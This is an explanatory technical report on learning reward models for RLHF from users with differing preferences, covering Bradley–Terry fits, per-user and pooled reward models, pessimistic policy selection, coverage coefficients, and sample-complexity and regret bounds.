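# Sample-complexity and regret bounds for learning reward models from users with different preferences

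## Learning from users who disagree: the setting and what is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The usual version fits one numerical score, the reward, to everybody's judgements and then trains the model to give high-scoring answers. But people often want different answers to the same question, and since 2024 a branch of learning theory has studied what can be guaranteed when each user, or each type of user, has a separate reward function. Most of its results are bounds on how many judgements suffice to learn what each user wants, or on how much value users lose while the system is learning.

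### From comparisons to a policy

A user's question or instruction is a prompt, and the model's answer is a response. A policy is any rule, possibly a random one, that produces a response from a prompt, so a language model is a policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages that follow a model's initial training on text. First, the model learns to imitate responses that people have written. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the learned reward of its responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

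In one record of the second stage, from the public dataset PRISM, the prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that the president might have changed since then. The annotator preferred the second response. Developers collect such choices because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

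To turn choices into numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response a to response b, given prompt s, is

σ(R(s,a) − R(s,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, an annotator is equally likely to choose either. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the annotator chooses it with 73% probability, and if it is higher by 3, with 95% probability. These probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the annotator's choices, and no number of comparisons can reveal that constant. The constant doesn't affect which response is best for one person, but it can affect the result of a rule that multiplies several people's values together.

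The reward is usually linear, R(s,a) = ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩, where φ(s,a) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take φ from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed and hold it fixed, although real systems often continue to train it. Liu and colleagues give d = 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. With φ fixed, fitting θ is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences φ(s,a) − φ(s,b).

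The theory also simplifies the conversation to a contextual bandit. In each round, the system receives a prompt drawn independently of everything before it and responds, so no response influences a later prompt. The "context" in "contextual bandit" is the prompt. In the rest of this report, "user context" means whatever the system observes about the person asking, such as an identity, a type or a list of characteristics.

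### One reward function per user

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) uses the example prompt "What is a star?" One response describes a luminous sphere of plasma held together by gravity, and the other describes a giant glowing ball in the sky. A scientifically minded adult may prefer the first and a five-year-old the second, but a single reward function has to rank the two responses the same way for both users.

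With M users, the multi-user model gives each a reward function

R_m(s,a) = ⟨θ_m, φ(s,a)⟩, m = 1, …, M,

and assumes that user m's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with R_m. Everyone shares the features, and all disagreement sits in the weights θ_m. The model thereby separates two things that look alike in a pile of mixed comparisons. One person's inconsistency from day to day is noise, which σ describes and which more data averages out. A difference between θ_1 and θ_2 remains however much data arrives. A "user" need not be one person, either. In Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, it is a party, which may be an individual or a stakeholder group with several annotators answering for it. A user type is a set of users with the same reward function.

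The obvious method, fitting M separate reward models, is infeasible when each user supplies little data, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). A handful of comparisons cannot determine 4,096 weights. The survey describes two compromises: fitting one reward per cluster of similar annotators, or expressing every user's reward through a few shared components (a shared representation), so that only a few numbers must be learned for each person.

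### Three kinds of policy

Papers that start from this model give different kinds of guarantees, and readers can easily mistake one paper's guarantee for an answer to another paper's problem.

The most personalised output is a separate policy for each user. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) learn such policies, along with a reward model for each user, in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. This requires the system to identify the user and to have some of that user's comparisons.

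Lee and colleagues instead learn one policy π(x,s) that takes a user context x, such as age and education, along with the prompt s. If x only identifies which of the M users is present, this is the same as learning a separate policy for each user. If x describes the user's characteristics, the policy can also respond to a new user who has never compared any responses. This approach assumes that the reward depends on the user only through x, so two users with the same recorded characteristics must want the same responses.

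Another option is a policy π(s) that treats all users alike. Zhong and colleagues aim for this as a collective decision. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for wanting such a policy: the system may be unable to observe a user's type when in use, and on some matters a common standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste.

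Developers may record context while collecting comparisons that the system does not receive when in use. Lee and colleagues consider feedback that comes mostly from college students for a model that will serve preschool children, with no information at the time of use about who is asking. Every child then gets the same response to a given prompt. The recorded contexts still help because the learner can use them to work out what children want and weight its policy towards those preferences. A reward model fitted without contexts would still reflect mainly what the students want.

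### Suboptimality, sample complexity and regret

The value J(π) of a policy is the true reward its responses earn on average. Its suboptimality is the shortfall from a benchmark policy π*:

SubOpt(π) = J(π*) − J(π).

With a single reward function, the natural choice for π* is the policy that gives the best response to each prompt under that reward. With several users, researchers have to decide which policy to use as π*. Lee and colleagues compare π(x,s) with the best policy that receives user contexts, and π(s) with the best policy that does not. Two policies can therefore both have zero suboptimality even though one serves users far better. Zhong and colleagues compare each policy with the one that scores highest on a welfare function, which combines all users' values into one number.

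In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed dataset with n comparisons from each user and returns a policy that is assessed once. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that suffices to bring suboptimality below a tolerance ε with high probability. In the online setting, the learner acts for T rounds, collecting a comparison and updating in each. Regret is the suboptimality summed over those rounds. For a single reward function, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) sums the gap in reward, net of the drift penalty, between the best policy in an allowed class and each round's policy. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, uses the same one-round loss in both settings, summing it over rounds online and evaluating it once offline. This loss is the reward of the best response for the user minus the reward of the response that the learned model ranks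 first for that user.

Once the benchmark is fixed, papers still differ in which responses count toward regret. Kang's learner shows users randomly sampled responses to collect choices, but only the top-ranked response counts. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits*, count both displayed responses, so the regret in one round is 2R_m(s,a*) − R_m(s,a₁) − R_m(s,a₂), where a* is the user's best option. The two displayed responses may be the same, so the regret can reach zero. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, use the same sum but require two different responses. Even a system with perfect knowledge of the user would therefore have regret equal to the gap between the best and second-best responses in every round. Puech and colleagues subtract this minimum and report the remainder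 as excess regret.

| Work | What the policy receives | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Prompt | Best response under the one reward everyone shares |
| Lee and colleagues, contexts available | Prompt and user context | Best policy that receives both |
| Lee and colleagues, contexts unavailable | Prompt | Best policy that receives only the prompt |
| Zhong and colleagues | Prompt | Best single policy under a chosen welfare function |
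| Kang | Prompt and user identity | Each user's best response; only the top-ranked response counts |
| Wang and colleagues | Options and user identity | Each user's best option; both displayed options count |
| Puech and colleagues | Prompt and the user's choices so far | Each user's best response; both count, less the floor |

### An example with two responses

In a simple example, one prompt has two responses, A and B. Half the users get reward 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other half get the reverse. A new, randomly chosen user arrives each round, and the policy has no information about which half this user belongs to.

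Suppose the policy gives A with probability p. Users who value A then receive p on average and users who value B receive 1 − p, so the overall average is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. Each user's own best response is worth 1, so the policy's regret against that benchmark is ½ per round and T/2 over T rounds. Learning does not reduce this regret, because the learner can know both reward functions exactly and still not know who is asking. Against the best single policy, the regret is zero, since no single policy averages more than ½.

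*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) gives a general formula for this gap. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers A to B, and let E be the average over users. Without knowledge of the user, the best achievable value is the larger of E[z] and 1 − E[z]. With that knowledge, it is E[max(z, 1 − z)]. If half of users always choose A and the rest always choose B, the two values are 1/2 and 1. If nine users in ten always choose A and the tenth always chooses B, the values are 0.9 and 1, and the whole loss of 0.1 falls on the minority. The paper adds that the gain from personalising typically grows with disagreement, but only disagreement about which response is better creates a gap. If all users lean towards A, some strongly and some barely, the two values are equal.

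*Instrument-Armed Bandits* (2017) had already described this kind of permanent loss in experiments where the learner can encourage a treatment but some subjects do not comply. In this setting, any algorithm's regret against the best treatment for each hidden type of subject generally grows in proportion to T, and the paper concludes that this measure cannot separate good algorithms from bad ones. That is a sound reason to prefer the weaker benchmark when types stay hidden, although the users' loss is the same under either benchmark.

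The loss does shrink if the same person stays for several rounds. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (2020) studies a hidden state that stays fixed, so the learner can infer it from feedback. In the example, the system could show A and B together once and then keep giving the one this person chose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses the response whose reward is higher by 1 73% of the time, so the expected loss in each later round falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the system collects three such choices and follows the majority, the expected loss falls to about 0.18.

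"The best single policy" is an incomplete benchmark without a rule for weighing the users. Always giving A and tossing a coin between A and B have the same average value, but the worst-off user gets 0 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Zhong and colleagues' main guarantees compare only with policies that give one fixed response to each prompt, so the coin toss would have a suboptimality of minus 1/2 when judged by the worst-off user.

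Population averages can mislead in evaluation for much the same reason. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size that choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that predicts these probabilities the wrong way round. The model correctly predicts the overall rate of 50% but is off by 0.6 for each group. They argue that anyone who claims success has to state whose preferences define it.

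### How to read a bound

The basic result for one reward function, which Zhu and colleagues state, is that with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated weights is at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

These bounds give more weight to errors in directions that the dataset compares often. If the data also cover the responses that the benchmark policy would give, a suitably cautious policy has suboptimality of the same order as the weighted error. Both bounds are commonly shortened to √(d/n).

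Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and reaching error ε takes about C²d/ε² comparisons. With d = 4,096, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, that is roughly 410,000. Higher confidence requires few extra comparisons, because cutting the failure probability δ to one in a million adds only about 14 to the 4,096.

If the constant C were 3, the 410,000 would become 3.7 million, and many papers never work out how large C is. It can be large when rewards are far apart because, as Lee and colleagues point out, choices then become nearly certain and carry little information. By the formula in Liu and colleagues' survey, a comparison between responses whose rewards differ by 5 carries nearly forty times less information than one between equally good responses with the same difference in features. Such a bound is therefore good evidence of how the need for data grows with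 d, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how many annotators to hire.

Park and colleagues define the standard symbols: O(·) is an upper bound up to a constant factor, Ω(·) is a lower bound up to a constant factor, and Õ(·) is an upper bound that also omits powers of logarithms. These omitted factors can be large. When d is 4,096, its natural logarithm is about 8.3, so omitting a single factor of log d from the number of comparisons can hide an eightfold difference in data. An upper bound shows that some number of comparisons is enough for a particular method, while a lower bound shows that no method in a stated class can succeed with fewer than some number. If method X has a smaller upper bound than method Y, X may be better, or someone may only have analysed it more carefully.

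The important property of regret is how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. Leaving constants aside, after a million rounds a regret of T/2 is 500,000, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round goes to zero. The choice of measure alone can change the growth rate. Kang notes that regret can keep growing logarithmically under a criterion that includes the drift penalty, even where it stays bounded under the top-ranked-response criterion.

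### From one reward function to many

Zhu and colleagues' 2023 analysis assumed a single reward function, and much of the later work extends it. Two groups working independently produced the first multi-user guarantees in 2024. In March, Zhong and colleagues released the first version of their paper on learning the rewards of known parties and choosing one policy for all of them. In April, Park and colleagues gave guarantees for personal reward models, for clusters of users and for a single aggregated model. In December, Lee and colleagues replaced the fixed list of parties with user contexts.

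In February 2025, Wang and colleagues studied the online problem with users who fall into k types, where the grouping is unknown. They proved regret of order d√(kT), compared with d√T for a single user. The extra factor of √k depends on the number of types, not the number of users. In the same month, Shirali and colleagues showed that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to determine the average reward across user types.

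In May 2026, Kang proved that total regret can stay bounded however long the system runs if the users' weights vary in enough directions, and that without such variety regret grows at least logarithmically for a broad class of learners. In October 2026, Puech and colleagues dropped the assumption that users come back. In their setting, users arrive one after another, ask a short series of questions (24 in the tutoring benchmark released by Puech and colleagues) and leave. What the system learns about a user helps that user only during the session, but the system also learns about the population from finished sessions, which gives it a better starting point for the next user.

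## How many comparisons one user's reward model needs

Learning a separate reward model for each of M users means solving the single-user problem M times, so the single-user bound gives the number of comparisons needed for each user. Zhu and colleagues derive this bound by first bounding the error in the estimated weights, then choosing a policy that is robust to an error of that size.

### Fitting the weights

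Suppose a user has made n comparisons. For comparison i, let x_i be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and let y_i be 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 otherwise. Maximum likelihood picks the weights θ̂ that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

ℓ(θ) = −avg_i [ y_i log σ(⟨θ, x_i⟩) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−⟨θ, x_i⟩) ],

where avg_i is the average over the n comparisons. Zhu and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most L and weight vectors length at most B. Every reward then lies between −R and R, with R = LB, and two rewards differ by at most 2R.

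The distance between θ̂ and the true weights θ* depends on how sharply the loss curves around θ* and on how large a gradient the randomness in the user's choices produces at θ*.

The curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) is avg_i σ′(⟨θ, x_i⟩) x_i x_iᵀ, where σ′(z) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)) is the slope of the logistic curve. This slope is 1/4 at z = 0 and shrinks as z moves away from zero in either direction. Since ⟨θ, x_i⟩ stays between −2R and 2R, the slope never drops below

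γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2R) + e^(2R)).

Let Σ = avg_i x_i x_iᵀ, a matrix that records how often the comparisons tested each direction in feature space, and let ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). For any error Δ,

ℓ(θ* + Δ) − ℓ(θ*) − ⟨∇ℓ(θ*), Δ⟩ ≥ (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ.

This property is strong convexity. In every direction that the data cover, the loss rises at least as fast as a parabola.

The tilt is the gradient ∇ℓ(θ*) = −avg_i V_i x_i, where V_i is y_i minus its expected value. Each V_i averages zero, so the tilt does too. Its squared length in the Σ⁻¹ norm averages at most d/(4n), because each of the d directions contributes at most 1/(4n). Since each V_i lies between −1 and 1, a standard concentration inequality then bounds the squared length by order (d + log(1/δ))/n with probability 1 − δ.

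Since θ̂ minimises the loss, ℓ(θ̂) is no larger than ℓ(θ*). With Δ = θ̂ − θ*, the strong convexity inequality then gives (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{Σ⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_Σ. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ and inserting the bound on the tilt gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The weights within this distance of θ̂ form the confidence set, an ellipsoid that is longer in directions the user's comparisons tested less often. If the comparisons never tested some direction, Σ has no inverse, so Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, which doesn't change the order of the bound.

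### Choosing a policy by its worst plausible value

The obvious next step is to give the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues show that this can fail however many comparisons there are. Their counterexample has one prompt and four responses, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
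| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one comparison of a₂ with a₃, in which the user picks the worse response, a₂, with probability 27%. When this happens, the fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy chooses a₁ or a₂, losing at least 1. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ can't correct this, because both responses have the first feature. So the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error measured by ‖·‖_Σ shrank as predicted, but the policy stayed bad.

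Pessimism avoids the trap by scoring each policy at the lowest value that any weights in the confidence set give it. Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v a fixed reference vector. The score is

Ĵ(π) = min over θ in the set of ⟨θ, φ̄(π) − v⟩,

which is roughly the estimated value minus a penalty, equal to the radius of the confidence set times ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}. The learner returns the policy π̂ with the highest score. In the example, as long as the set contains the true weights, a₁ can't score above its true reward of −0.9. With v = 0, a₃ scores exactly 0, and a₄ scores about 0.1 minus a penalty that shrinks like 1/√n, so with enough data the learner picks a₄. The user never saw a₄ in any comparison. It was enough that comparing a₁ with a₂ revealed the weight of the one feature that separates a₄ from a₃.

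To prove the general guarantee, measure J relative to the same v, which shifts every policy's value equally, and split the suboptimality into three differences:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The difference Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score of any policy. The difference Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains θ*, because a minimum over the set can't exceed the value at one of its members. That leaves J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), the amount by which pessimism undervalues the benchmark policy. Both θ* and the weights that attain the minimum lie within one radius of θ̂, so

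SubOpt(π̂) ≤ (2C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The last factor, the coverage coefficient, involves only the benchmark policy. A learner that picks the response with the highest estimated reward needs good data on every response, since any rarely sampled response may look best by chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the gain from pessimism as replacing "all-policy" coverage with "single-policy" coverage.

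### What poor coverage costs

Suppose the benchmark differs from v by one unit in a single feature, and only a share p of the comparisons are between options that differ in that feature, also by one unit. The coverage coefficient is then 1/√p. If p is 1%, 99 in every 100 comparisons are irrelevant, so the coefficient is 10 and the user needs 100 times as many comparisons as if all of them tested the feature.

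The reference vector v matters because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first feature's weight. The coverage coefficient of the first response is then infinite with v = 0, but 1 with v = (1, 0). Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

The coverage coefficient can also hide a further dependence on d. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and comparisons are spread evenly over 4,096 directions, a benchmark whose average features lie at distance 1 from v has a coverage coefficient of at least 32, which raises the number of comparisons about a thousandfold. The coefficient is smaller if the benchmark's features vary from prompt to prompt and partly cancel in the average.

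When the data do not cover a response, no estimator can recover its reward. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while response C, whose distinguishing feature no comparison tests, is worth 1 to one user and −1 to another. If the two users agree on everything else, they make each choice in the data with the same probability. A policy that gives C with probability q loses 1 − q for the user who likes C and q for the user who dislikes it, so it loses at least 1/2 for one of them, whatever n is. A pessimistic learner gives both users A. The user who likes C has no guarantee relative to the best policy, but Zhu and colleagues' bound also holds with any other reference policy in place of π*, so this user does nearly as well as under any policy that the data cover well.

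*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach from linear rewards to general classes of reward functions, and from single responses to whole sequences of actions. Its learner also fits by maximum likelihood, then chooses the policy that performs best under the worst-case reward function in a confidence set. A polynomial number of comparisons is enough to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, and the paper's lower bounds show that some such coverage condition is necessary.

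*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes optimising over these confidence sets as intractable for general reward classes, and offers a more efficient algorithm that still has a sample-complexity bound. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may not be possible to implement directly with a neural network. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the first-stage model as a practical substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

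### The constant that "≲" hides

Zhong and colleagues, like many later papers, write their bounds with the sign "≲", which omits constant factors just as O(·) does. One of these factors is 1/γ. Because the error bound is proportional to 1/γ, the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ²:

| R | Largest reward gap, 2R | Chance of choosing the better response at that gap | γ | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
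| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 164,000 |

These figures use the exponent 2R from Zhu and colleagues' proof. Their lemma prints R, but the gap between two rewards can reach 2R.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to the fact that comparisons measure the probability that the user prefers one response, rather than the reward itself. The error in the reward is roughly the error in that probability divided by the slope of the logistic curve. At two standard errors, it takes about 17 comparisons to distinguish a reward gap of 0 from a gap of 1 (probabilities of 50% and 73%), but about 1,000 to distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 (99.3% and 99.8%).

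The factor 1/γ² is larger than necessary when n is large. The proof uses only the bound that V_i lies between −1 and 1, but V_i is usually close to zero when a choice is nearly certain. Its variance is exactly the slope σ′, so the noise shrinks along with the curvature. In the classical large-sample theory of maximum likelihood, the number of comparisons needed therefore grows like 1/γ, which is about 9.5 at R = 1 and 405 at R = 3. These figures still assume the worst case, in which every comparison has the largest possible gap.

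Chen and colleagues remove the exponential dependence for a learner that can choose what to compare. Their algorithm first compares its responses with those of the initial model. When it finds a better policy, it compares against that policy instead, and it repeats this for about R_max stages, where R_max = 2R is the width of the reward range. This keeps the reward gaps small enough for choices to be informative, and the number of comparisons grows like d·R_max⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The analysis assumes that preference probabilities, rather than rewards, are linear in the features.

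At R = 3 the range is 6, and its seventh power is about 280,000, which is still more than the 164,000 in the table. At R = 5 the polynomial is much smaller, at 10 million against 485 million, although both figures leave out other constants. Chen and colleagues also tested which model should supply the second response in each comparison, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model in place of the annotator. After three rounds of training, the policy beat the initial model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the latest policy, and 89.4% when one came from the initial model. None of this helps a learner with a fixed dataset, because it can't choose which pairs to compare.

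### The cost of learning each user separately

The earlier count of 410,000 comparisons, for d = 4,096 and a target error of 0.1, is per user and assumes that the constants, including 1/γ and the coverage coefficient, equal 1. At R = 1, including the factor 1/γ² raises the count to 37 million, and using the large-sample factor 1/γ instead gives about 3.9 million.

For the guarantee to hold for all M users at once, each user's failure probability must fall from δ to δ/M, which changes log(1/δ) to log(M/δ). For 1,000 users, this adds only 7 to the 4,096. But the total number of comparisons grows in proportion to M, because one user's comparisons don't help learn another user's reward model, so 1,000 users would need about 410 million.

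The PRISM dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 1,500 participants, or about five per person. Even at ten comparisons per conversation, each participant would supply only about 53, and the 410,000 needed is more than 7,000 times that. Those 53 comparisons can test at most 53 of the 4,096 directions, so the confidence set has no useful limit in the rest. Collecting all 410,000 from one participant would take about 850 days at one comparison a minute for eight hours a day.

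Asking someone to rank nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but this helps less than 36 separate comparisons would, because they all come from one judgement and are not independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings into pairs gives an error bound of the same form, with n now counting rankings, and the bound does not improve as the rankings get longer. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples than splitting it into pairs. It also gave smaller errors in their simulations with rankings of four and nine items, and the advantage was larger with nine.

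### Whether a better method could need fewer

Zhu and colleagues also prove that every method has suboptimality of at least cΛ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage coefficient is at most Λ. Here c is a constant, and the lower bound holds when n is at least of order dΛ².

The construction uses d/3 prompts, each with its own features, so comparisons on one prompt give no information about the others. On each prompt, either a₁ or a₂ is better by a small gap, and the learner has to work out which. Each prompt gets 3n/d comparisons, but only a fraction 2/Λ² of them involve a₁, which leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) useful ones. That is too few to detect a gap much smaller than Λ√(d/n), so when the gap is that small, the learner chooses wrongly on a constant fraction of prompts.

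This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on d, n and coverage. But all the rewards in the construction are close to zero, where the logistic curve is steepest, so γ does not appear in the lower bound. The result therefore does not show how much of the exponential factor a better offline method could remove.

The lower bound also relies on problems whose gap shrinks as n grows. If the problem stays fixed and one response is clearly best, the learner can need far fewer comparisons. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, for a fixed class of reward models meeting its conditions, the expected loss from giving the top-ranked response falls exponentially in n. Reaching error ε then takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The constant depends on the class and must be large when the best responses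 are nearly tied.

Changing the objective can also speed up learning. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports bounds for bandit problems whose objective includes the drift penalty. The error in these problems falls like 1/n, so at ε = 0.1 the number of comparisons needed would drop by a factor of ten. But this error is the loss on the penalised objective, and the bound still includes the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, which grows in proportion to d for linear rewards. A tenth of 410,000 comparisons is still far more than a PRISM participant provides.

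The remaining way to reduce the number of comparisons is to learn fewer weights per user. Fifty-three comparisons are enough to learn about 13 weights at an error of 0.5, with constants again set to 1. Fitting each user's model separately can work at roughly that scale. In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues with 24 features and 24 parties, separately fitted models improved steadily as the smallest number of comparisons per party rose from 150 to 3,000. They remained less accurate than models fitted jointly through a shared representation.

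## What goes wrong when users are pooled into one reward model

The usual way to deal with the shortage of data per user is to fit one reward model to all the comparisons, ignoring who made each one. With 1,000 users who make 53 comparisons each, the pooled model is fit to 53,000 comparisons instead of 53, which would cut the estimation error by a factor of about 30 if everyone had the same rewards. When users differ, the pooled model still converges as data grow, but it may converge to a reward function that ranks responses differently from the users' average reward.

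### What a pooled fit converges to

Fix a prompt, and suppose a randomly chosen user compares responses a and b. The probability that a wins is

p(a,b) = avg_m σ(R_m(a) − R_m(b)).

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry fit minimises the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the pooled users' win rates to the model's, weighting each pair by how often it was compared. Usually no single reward function reproduces a mixed population's win rates exactly, so even with unlimited data the fitted model depends on which pairs the developers chose to compare.

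The pooled model can favour the option with the lower mean reward, because p is an average over users taken after applying the logistic curve, whereas the mean reward is taken before. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B by a reward gap of 2, and 40% prefer B to A by a gap of 4. B has the higher mean reward, by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. But the first group chooses A 88.1% of the time and the second chooses it 1.8% of the time, so A wins 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8%, or about 54%, of the pooled comparisons. The pooled model therefore converges to a reward gap of 0.14 in favour of A. The second group's reward gap is twice as large as the first's, but this only means it chooses its preferred option 98% of the time instead of 88%.

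More data makes the pooled model more likely to make this mistake. If each comparison comes from a new random user, the model favours A about 76% of the time after 100 comparisons and about 99% of the time after 1,000. Fitting the same data differently wouldn't help, because the win rate would be the same if everyone preferred A by 0.14, and A would then be the right answer.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows which users the pooled fit discounts when rewards are linear and feature differences are Gaussian. The pooled weights point in the direction of a weighted average of the users' θ_m, where each user's influence is the average slope of the logistic curve over the comparisons. Users with strong preferences are mostly on the flat parts of the curve, so they have less influence. If the standard deviation of reward gaps is 1 for one user and 5 for another, the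 average slopes are about 0.21 and 0.075. The second user's preferences are five times as strong but pull the pooled weights only about 1.8 times as hard. As preferences become very strong, the average slope shrinks in inverse proportion to their strength, so the pull levels off at about 1.9 times that of the first user. The paper states instead that the pull of the most extreme users falls to zero, which does not follow under its Gaussian assumption.

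Asking the same person repeatedly would supply the missing information. If a user prefers a to b with probability p, one comparison gives an estimate of p, and k comparisons of the same pair also give an estimate of p^k, the chance of k wins in a row. These powers determine the user's reward gap, because

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) uses this series to show that, when mean rewards differ by at least g, on the order of log(1/g) repetitions per user and prompt are enough to rank responses correctly. It also proves that no method can succeed with a smaller order. In the example with A and B, the sum of the series averaged over users has the wrong sign until the twelfth term is included, so an estimator that cuts the series off would need each user to compare A with B twelve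 times. The answers would also have to be independent, but people who have just answered a question will probably repeat their answer.

### The pooled ranking is a Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled ranking of a and b also depends on how they do against everything else. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study comparisons influenced by "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the user is. They prove that the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda count,

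BC(a) = avg_b p(a,b),

which is how often a would beat a randomly chosen response. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to appear. It also assumes that the model can give each response any reward at all, subject to a small penalty on the squared rewards that guarantees a unique solution. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each response a gives

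Σ_b σ(R̂(a) − R̂(b)) + cR̂(a) = Σ_b p(a,b),

where c depends on the strength of the penalty, and a counts as winning half its comparisons with itself. The left side is the same increasing function of R̂(a) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward. The result covers only the order of the rewards, and it need not hold for a linear model with few features or for data that compare some pairs more than others.

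A Borda count can rank responses incorrectly even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens in some populations. In the following example, each user always chooses the response with the higher reward.

| Share of users | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 39% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
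| Mean reward | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Borda count | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

A beats both B and C by 51% to 49% and has the highest mean reward. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, which puts B first in the pooled ranking. If the developers had left C out of the data, the pooled model would have ranked A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order does match the order of mean rewards when users' deviations from the mean reward are independent and identically distributed across responses, under a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions fail when one response matters far more to some people than the rest do. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly high-income customers, most of whom would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model therefore learns to leave it out, which does great harm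 to the few who need it. They also point out that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

If users' deviations from the mean reward are symmetric, the response that wins most comparisons of a pair also has the higher mean reward. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the logistic loss with one that counts only how often the model predicts the wrong winner. In simulations with artificial personas modelled on real people, where they did not impose symmetry, the new loss reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of pairs. Their method still uses anonymous comparisons, so it cannot correct the example with gaps of 2 and 4, where the deviations are asymmetric.

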